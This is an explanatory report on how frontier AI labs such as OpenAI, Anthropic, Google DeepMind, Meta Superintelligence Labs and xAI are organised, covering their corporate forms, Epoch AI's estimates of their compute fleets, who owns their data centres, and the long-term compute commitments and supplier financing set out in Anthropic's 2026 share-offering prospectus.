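# How Frontier AI Labs Are Organised: Computing Power, Hiring and Influence over Regulation

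## What is a frontier AI lab, and what does it need to operate?

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. Five American-owned labs lead the field: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta Superintelligence Labs (Muse) and xAI (Grok). *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, also counts the leading Chinese labs, such as DeepSeek, as frontier developers because they compete worldwide on capability with fewer resources.

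That definition is relative, so a lab that falls behind no longer meets it, and lawmakers need a firmer one. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later modifications. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose yearly revenue is above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California’s SB 53*.

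### Two basic forms

OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies that rent nearly all of their compute, the computing capacity a lab uses to research, train and run its models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the biggest owners of cloud data centres, are called hyperscalers. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI are part of larger companies that own data centres, and each uses the share its parent allocates.

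An independent lab has to raise outside money and commit to computing capacity years before it knows how much it will sell. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion after reading the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 to go public. A lab inside a parent company can leave the financing to the parent, but it competes with the parent's other businesses for machines. DeepMind, for example, shares Google's data centres with Google's everyday business and its cloud customers, and cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic.

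Neither kind of lab has a clear boundary. Epoch AI does not know how much of DeepMind's computing power supports Google's ordinary products instead of frontier models. Hyperscalers resell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, running them in their own data centres for their own customers. The developer may have no operational control over those machines, and so be unable to switch them to research. The two kinds of lab also trade with each other. SpaceX, xAI's parent, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, both rivals of xAI.

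### How the five took their present shape

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the oldest frontier AI lab, in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Google ran a second research team, Google Brain, until 2023, when it merged the two into Google DeepMind.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Its leaders came to think donations would never pay for the compute they wanted, so in 2019 they set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the non-profit, that could raise money from investors and pay them a capped return. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a large stake. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. The newsletter writer Parekh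 (2026) expected a listing in 2027 in *AI*.

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-presidents for research and for safety and policy, and several colleagues who left OpenAI with them, according to the business analysts at Contrary Research. It too is a public benefit corporation. The latest version of its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta don't have this duty, because those companies are ordinary corporations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said the duty could lead some investors to value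 the shares lower. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, the largest share offering on record, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Meta had done AI research for more than a decade before it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new division. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

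xAI has changed form most recently. Musk fell out with OpenAI and started xAI in 2023 as a competitor. By early 2026 its holding company, which also owned the social network X, had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). That February SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, announced that it was buying xAI, a deal that Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, linked to Musk's plan for data centres in space. The combined company had a value of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and in June it raised $75 billion from its own share offering. So xAI got from a sister company, and then from that company's shareholders, the backing that Anthropic had to seek in its own name.

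xAI also changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk said in October that the lab would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence".

### Compute, training and inference

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, a program runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating this over enormous amounts of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Labs use AI chips because most of the arithmetic in both training and inference can be done in parallel. The *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a project that published a scenario of AI's near future, says these chips handle parallel work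 far better than ordinary processors do.

Labs also use compute for experiments, in addition to training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A headline figure for the cost of training one model therefore leaves out much of what the lab had to spend before it could train it.

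Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI measures fleets in H100-equivalents rather than by number of chips. The unit is named after Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion low-precision (8-bit) operations a second. To convert a fleet, Epoch divides its chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast, so the roughly 700,000 at an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic equal about 470,000. The world's total passed 15 million around the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. How much of that peak a lab gets in practice depends on memory, the links between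 chips and the quality of the software, so two fleets with the same total can differ in useful output.

California's threshold is 10^26 operations. One H100 at its full rated speed would need about 1,600 years to perform that many, and 100,000 of them would need six days. xAI had the smallest fleet of the five labs at the end of 2025, about 615,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, which is enough to reach the threshold in roughly a day. Real runs take several times longer because no lab gets the full rated speed out of its chips, but the threshold is still well below the frontier. As chips improve, it will cover developers far behind the five leaders, and the revenue test will become more important for singling out the largest.

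### The working parts of a lab

Researchers begin work on a new model by testing changes to the design, data or training method on small models and keeping what works. They depend on infrastructure engineers, who have to keep tens of thousands of chips working on a single job for weeks, catch failures and restart the run from the last saved copy. The product team then turns the model into a chatbot, a coding tool or a service for other companies' software. This brings in revenue and gives the researchers a record of where the model fails. But chips used to serve customers are unavailable for experiments, so a successful product can leave research short of chips unless the lab keeps adding capacity.

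Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and they work on training methods to prevent both. They need early access to each model, their own compute, and enough time before launch to act on a bad result. Security staff mainly guard the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model without the cost of training it. They need researchers to accept limits on access. The policy team deals with legislators and regulators and relies on the safety team for its facts. In California, SB 53 has made that link compulsory, because it requires work that a policy team cannot do without test results. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess those risks and publish transparency reports, according to the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

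Labs divide these jobs differently and often reorganise them. By August 2025 Meta had split its new division into four groups: one for large language models under Wang, one for fundamental research, one for products and applied research, and one for infrastructure. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for twelve years, left in November 2025 after the company asked him to report to Wang. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he told the *Financial Times*, according to The Next Web. None of the four groups is dedicated to safety, security or policy. A lab inside a big company can use its parent's security engineers, lawyers and lobbyists, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have had to hire their own.

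### Why compute, researchers and permission are hard to replace

Few companies design AI chips that labs can use at scale. Nvidia leads, and the others that matter are Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Engineers have to rework software tuned for one company's chips to use it on another's, and developers have tended to use Nvidia's. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), a survey of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site, found that many of the top American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, while few besides Google used Google's. The survey relies on what developers choose to disclose and leaves out models that labs keep to themselves, including most of the leading ones. Anthropic, by contrast, splits its work between Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and Epoch AI thinks that Amazon's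 made up about half of its fleet, measured by power, at the end of 2025. A lab willing to pay for the engineering can thus depend less on any one chip designer, but it still needs someone's data centres. These take years to plan and build, and OpenAI reportedly holds most of its capacity on long contracts partly for that reason.

Few people have trained a frontier model, partly because the only way to learn is by doing it, and hardly anyone outside the labs has the machines. The history of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, illustrates this. Meta reportedly offered about $1 billion for the company, and after Murati refused, it hired five of the founding team one at a time. Three others returned to OpenAI and one joined xAI. One of the three, Luke Metz, had moved to Meta by August 2026, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke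 Metz*. About two weeks later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that the best-paid of Meta's five was leaving. These are the most sought-after people in the field, so their careers are poor evidence about ordinary engineers, whom a lab can replace more easily. But they suggest that a lab short of experienced leaders will mostly find them at a competitor.

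A frontier lab depends on several kinds of government permission, including building permits and grid connections for data centres, licences to export chips, and approval to sell shares. Anthropic, for example, could not sell shares to the public until its registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission took effect. Labs must also follow rules on what they test and disclose. A lab can choose where to seek some permissions, since states and countries compete to host data centres. But if it dislikes the terms for selling its products in the United States or the European Union, it can only accept them, try to change them, or give up its customers there.

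### Who has a hold over the labs

The people who run a lab share power over it with those who supply what it needs. Founders can keep control long after they have sold most of the company; Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, arranged to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Investors provide money but may not get a say in return. Suppliers of chips and cloud capacity can set prices and decide whose orders to fill first. Staff can leave and take what they know with them.

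Governments regulate the labs and also buy from them. Rival labs compete for the same chips and people, and Google and SpaceX may own the data centre where a competitor's model runs. Universities train many of the researchers, then lose them to employers with far more compute. Communities around data centres supply land, water and electricity, though the profits usually go elsewhere, and they influence projects mainly through local permits.

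## How much computing power does each lab have, and who owns it?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had access to more compute than any other frontier lab, and it owned almost none of it. Labs rarely disclose how many chips they use, so the best public figures are estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026. These include all the chips a lab could use for research, training or inference, whoever owned them, but exclude chips that the lab's parent company rented to others or kept for its other businesses. The figures below are in H100-equivalents.

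| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
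| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI itself, now SpaceX |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have had the most computing power. Epoch is almost certain that Anthropic had much less than OpenAI, and thinks xAI was probably fifth. Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher figure for xAI, 635,000 (587,000 to 787,000), which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of a new building phase was already running.

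### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

Epoch starts from whatever companies or journalists have revealed, usually electric power or spending, and converts it into a number of chips. It gives each uncertain input a range, then many times over picks a random value from each range and calculates the lab's total. The middle result is the published estimate, and 90% of the results fall inside the interval. The width of an interval therefore depends on Epoch's judgement of how wrong each input might be.

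OpenAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed its year-end power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI thinks these figures refer to IT power, the most that the computing equipment itself can draw. It gives a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other overheads, which would mean OpenAI had fewer chips. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, since OpenAI used almost no others. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year, but its compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and typical rental prices, is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate based on power.

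For Anthropic, Epoch had no such disclosure and had to piece the estimate together:

1. OpenAI told its investors in a memo, which later leaked, that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch's central value is about 1,380 megawatts (MW).
2. Epoch attributes 52% of that power to Trainium2, Amazon's own chip, judging by the size of the Indiana campus. The other 48% went to Nvidia and Google chips.
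3. A Trainium2 draws about 871 watts, including its share of the server, so one megawatt runs about 1,150 of them. Each has 0.66 times the rated speed of an H100, which makes 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt. For the Nvidia and Google chips Epoch uses 977, midway between its figures for the two companies.
4. About 718 MW of Trainium2 gives 541,000 H100-equivalents, and the remaining 662 MW gives 647,000. The total is 1.19 million.

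The power figure is the least reliable input. It comes from a rival that was trying to impress its own investors and had a reason to make Anthropic look small. Epoch therefore allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. With the other inputs fixed, that range alone would put the total between about 860,000 and 1.64 million, which is most of the width of the published interval. The Trainium2 share is also a guess, and Amazon has not published power specifications for the chip, but errors here affect the estimate less. Raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

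Anthropic's spending casts some doubt on the calculation. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo credited it with about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or may have paid less for Amazon and Google chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. The capacity of individual sites fits the calculation better. The Indiana campus had 470,000 H100-equivalents, and an Amazon site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also used had about 200,000 more, which is consistent with the calculated 541,000. This is only a partial check, since Epoch had already used the Indiana campus to set the Trainium2 share.

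Epoch also treats Anthropic and OpenAI differently when a cloud company runs their models for its own customers. It counts those machines for Anthropic, which pays for them, and they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't pay for them. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter, to about 2.2 million.

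### How much goes to research and how much to customers

A lab's total computing power is a poor guide to how fast it can develop new models unless you also know how much of it is used to serve customers. Half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research. That half came to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $8 billion.

Anthropic leans more towards research. Most of its compute spending went to research and training in both 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though its sales had grown enormously by then. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for those six months at $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went on serving customers. If more than half of Anthropic's fleet was doing research at the end of 2025, that was at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, and the company may have been closer to OpenAI in research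 computing power than in total computing power.

Anthropic can afford this partly because its customers pay well for the compute they use. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute of all kinds, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). A surge in demand could quickly change how it divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs let the public track three things: how they allocate compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents.

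Google and Meta publish no comparable split for their labs. For Google, Epoch looked at an item in Alphabet's accounts that consists mainly of shared AI research and came to $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year. Google's own chips cost it much less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's, so DeepMind may well have had more research compute than OpenAI. But the item also includes salaries, data, legal costs and philanthropy, and Epoch treats it as weak evidence.

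### Who owns the machines

The two independent labs own little of their computing power, as Anthropic's spending illustrates. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) takes both figures from the company's prospectus.

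A single cluster may have several owners. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which Anthropic leases both more than 1 GW of Google TPU chips and the space that houses them. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. Other companies own the buildings and lease them to Fluidstack, a cloud start-up, which leases the space to Anthropic.

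Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors. Its partners will find the land and power, and build and run the sites. Forlini describes these as Anthropic's own data centres, though Anthropic will still be leasing them.

Google and Meta own most of their machines, but it is hard to work out how many of them their AI labs can use. Google has more AI compute than any other company, roughly a quarter of the world's. Epoch estimates that Google had bought about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 3.4 million of these were running, since chips take months to install. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. DeepMind's share is still unclear, because the cloud half includes business customers' use of Gemini, which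 Epoch counts as DeepMind's, and the other half includes advertising, search, maps and self-driving cars, which Epoch doesn't.

Epoch assumes that DeepMind's research and models used 35% of the cloud half of Google's computing power and 57% of the rest. That is 46% of all the computing power Google had running, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch thinks any share from a third to two-thirds is plausible. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone use about 40% of Google's computing power. If so, adding ordinary users' conversations with Gemini could push DeepMind's share past half. That would leave almost nothing for Google's other internal uses, which is hard to believe because Google earns most of its money from advertising.

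Meta's accounts don't show how much of its computing power goes to its AI lab either. Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram, and these recommender systems are themselves large AI models. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but not all capital spending is on AI. Some analysts guessed on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised the lab more compute per researcher than any competitor offers. Epoch estimates that the lab gets 52% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Meta had running, plus a small rented amount. Its range, which it calls "vibe-sy", is 33% to 80%.

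A parent company can also change its lab's share of computing power without signing a new contract. Google could roughly double DeepMind's compute if it were willing to leave its cloud customers and its own products short, or it could reduce the lab's share. OpenAI and Anthropic can't increase or decrease their compute as easily, because they have to find extra capacity on the market and have already committed to pay for much of their future supply.

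### The labs' share of the world's compute

The five totals in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but buyers had not installed them all. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the installed compute, and the labs at Google and Meta roughly another 15%. So the five leading labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

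The September estimates are consistent with this. The labs' share is 38% on the three-month assumption and close to half on the six-month assumption, although in the six-month case Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, which slightly lowers the labs' total. The rest of the world's compute went to smaller developers, to companies running models that anyone can download, to AI for images, biology and robotics, and to recommender systems like Meta's.

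Epoch expects the share to rise, mainly because of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Demand for AI that writes software and carries out long tasks rose sharply in 2026, which increased both companies' revenue and made it easier for them to raise money for chips. Anthropic's annualised sales rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year. The big cloud companies, which build most of the computing capacity, were increasing their capital spending by only about 70% a year.

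Later figures support the forecast. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year. The computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The labs' compute has probably grown faster than their spending, since each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve.

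The labs' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's total for very long. Suppose two labs have 20% of the world's compute between them and their share grows by a third each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only about as fast as the industry can build. For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Epoch thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

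### What is running and what is still planned

The labs have announced plans for far more capacity than they have. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and told investors in April 2026 that it planned to reach 30 GW by 2030. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW, if the leaked memo is right, and has signed agreements for at least 14.8 GW since October 2025. The 14.8 GW figure is a count by the news site The Information, which 龙 relayed in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn in September. Anthropic may never use all of it, and builders may struggle to get sites, grid connections, permits and parts.

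The largest amount of compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

**Anthropic.** The largest site built for the company is the Indiana campus, part of Amazon's Project Rainier. It drew more than 600 MW in late 2025, and Amazon added about 200,000 H100-equivalents there in the first half of 2026. In May Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. The Indiana expansion and Colossus 1 alone would bring Anthropic's total to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic will also lease five more data centres through Fluidstack. These are to provide 1,428 MW, slightly more than Anthropic's whole fleet drew at the end of 2025. Wallstreetcn reported that some of the Fluidstack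 capacity was already in use by September.

**OpenAI.** The company's programme of giant campuses is called Stargate. When Epoch published its estimates in September, only one of them was operating, an Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, and it was less powerful than Amazon's in Indiana. Most of OpenAI's 2025 compute was therefore in other data centres. The next campuses are much bigger:

- Stargate New Mexico is under construction. Oracle will own the chips, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2028, nearly three times OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.
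- Stargate Frontier, in Shackelford County, Texas, belongs to Vantage Data Centers. Construction was well under way in October 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...*, reported that the state had approved 2,582 MW of gas engines to power it, after an earlier permit that covered less than half of what the campus needs.
- The largest, in Ohio, is to have 10 GW. SB Energy, part of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building it on the site of a former uranium plant and will own and run it. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, gave 2028 as the date for the first 800 MW, 8% of the headline figure. Construction is to continue until 2032.

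OpenAI has also ordered 457 MW of AMD chips from TensorWave, a small cloud company. The first are due in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026). The figures in this section measure different things. The 10 GW in Ohio refers to new energy infrastructure and the 2,582 MW in Texas is the capacity of a power plant, while Epoch believes the 1.9 GW is the power the chips themselves consume.

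**xAI.** SpaceX owns both Colossus sites, near Memphis, Tennessee. They had about 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and about 1.4 million by the middle of 2026. Epoch expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million by early 2027. SpaceX's own lab has gained much less than the sites have, because SpaceX leases some of their capacity to others. Renting out Colossus 1 left the lab with about 1.1 million at most, and Google's lease of 110,000 chips from October takes away about 280,000 more.

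**Google DeepMind.** Chip deliveries are a better guide to Google's computing power than any one campus. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing power as in the quarter before. Together they have the computing power of about 2 million H100s, more than DeepMind's estimated fleet had nine months earlier. However, some of them are for Anthropic, and chips may not start running until months after Broadcom ships them. Google has also decided to rent computing power from SpaceX, which suggests that even the largest owner of AI compute is short of it.

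**Meta.** In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced two data centre campuses, Prometheus in Ohio, which was to reach 1 GW in 2026, and Hyperion in Louisiana, which could grow to 5 GW over several years. Meta has also signed contracts to rent computing power from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius. Epoch thinks that only a little of this rented capacity was running by the end of 2025, so the table includes little of it.

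## What power do suppliers gain when a lab rents its compute?

A supplier that rents computing capacity to a frontier lab gets a claim on the lab's money, often for many years, and an early view of how fast the lab expects to grow, but it rarely gets a vote. The most detailed evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 and amended three times before its November listing. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, and the labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly use their parent companies' computers, so Anthropic's terms may not be typical.

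### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft commit it to a fixed minimum spend, whether or not it uses the capacity. Two of the minimums rose while the company was preparing to go public. Google's rose from about $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft's rose from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The contract dates below come mainly from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the exit terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

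| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to put right, or for any block of capacity it doesn't deliver |
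| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the Google or Amazon minimum, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if it bought only $60 billion of computing from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $50 billion for capacity it had never used. It would still owe this money if it lost customers or found a cheaper supplier.

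The SpaceX agreements are much easier to leave. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice after the initial periods, it would owe roughly three more months' fees, about $9.3 billion, and avoid the rest of the $120.5 billion. Amazon's $110 billion would still be due if Anthropic left that agreement.

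SpaceX can also end the deal on 90 days' notice. The capacity it rents to Anthropic includes all of Colossus 1, equal to almost a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Nobody can build a replacement in three months. A short notice period therefore favours whichever side can more easily find another partner. While chips are scarce, that is probably SpaceX, which also owns a competing lab.

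Anthropic's reliance on SpaceX grew quickly. The first agreements, in May 2026, were worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the agreed monthly fee had risen about two and a half times. According to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was also training Grok 5.

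A lab also has to pay more for compute if it wants to stay free to leave a supplier than if it commits years ahead. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half its compute bill, and told investors that this currently cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue grew by almost half.

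### Why the totals run from $542 billion to $900 billion

Press reports on the October filing gave very different figures for what Anthropic had promised to spend. Forlini gave the lowest, $542 billion to $567 billion, by adding $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips to $417 billion for what she described as a deal Anthropic signed with various providers on 31 December 2025. Google and other providers are to deliver the TPU chips between 2028 and 2031.

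The $417 billion is most likely a running total of many agreements, some of which Anthropic signed months after the date attached to it. That date, 31 December 2025, is when the company closed its yearly accounts. Anthropic signed its big contract with Google in March 2026, its contract with Amazon in April, and its SpaceX agreements from May onwards. The lengths of the agreements, which range from one to twenty years, also suggest that the figure combines many deals. The November amendment uses another accounting date, giving a total for agreements signed "as of and after" 30 September 2026.

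Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, put Anthropic's cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, and its total commitments at up to $750 billion including chip leases. The difference is close to the sum of a $125.2 billion equipment lease from Broadcom and the top of the TPU estimate, which is probably how he reached it. He attributed at least $389.9 billion of the cloud purchases to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. That figure equals the three minimums in the October filing plus SpaceX's $120.5 billion maximum, so it combines money Anthropic must pay with money it can avoid paying.

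The October filing left the official total blank. The amendment of 2 November put it at $895.4 billion, and the next one raised it to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported. This total covers purchases and leases, including leases that haven't started, and nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. It leaves out the TPU estimate because what Anthropic pays will depend on prices, how much capacity arrives and how it is set up.

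Adding up individual contracts does not give a better answer. Zinner points out that some of the published amounts are minimums, some cover agreements that either side can cancel, and some depend on future deliveries. The total could also count the same money twice. For example, Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay rent that is already part of the equipment lease.

The payment schedule is more informative than the total. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the start of that year and raised about $117 billion more, after costs, by selling shares in November, so it can pay the first year's bills even if sales stop growing. Later bills will be harder to pay. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs by the end of 2030. If that includes the first year, the remainder averages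 about $117 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic's customers have made no matching promises. Kahn reported that around 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has tried to move them to multi-year contracts with minimums of their own. For now, it carries most of the risk that demand for AI will fall, and its suppliers have a legal claim on it if that happens.

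### The money that suppliers put in

Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. It promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until the end of 2030 if it met revenue targets and conditions in its compute agreements with other companies. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under an agreement signed in April. It promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity, so Amazon's financing grows with the business it gets from Anthropic.

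Seven suppliers then bought $26 billion of shares alongside the November listing, at the public price of $83 a share. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that both sales had closed.

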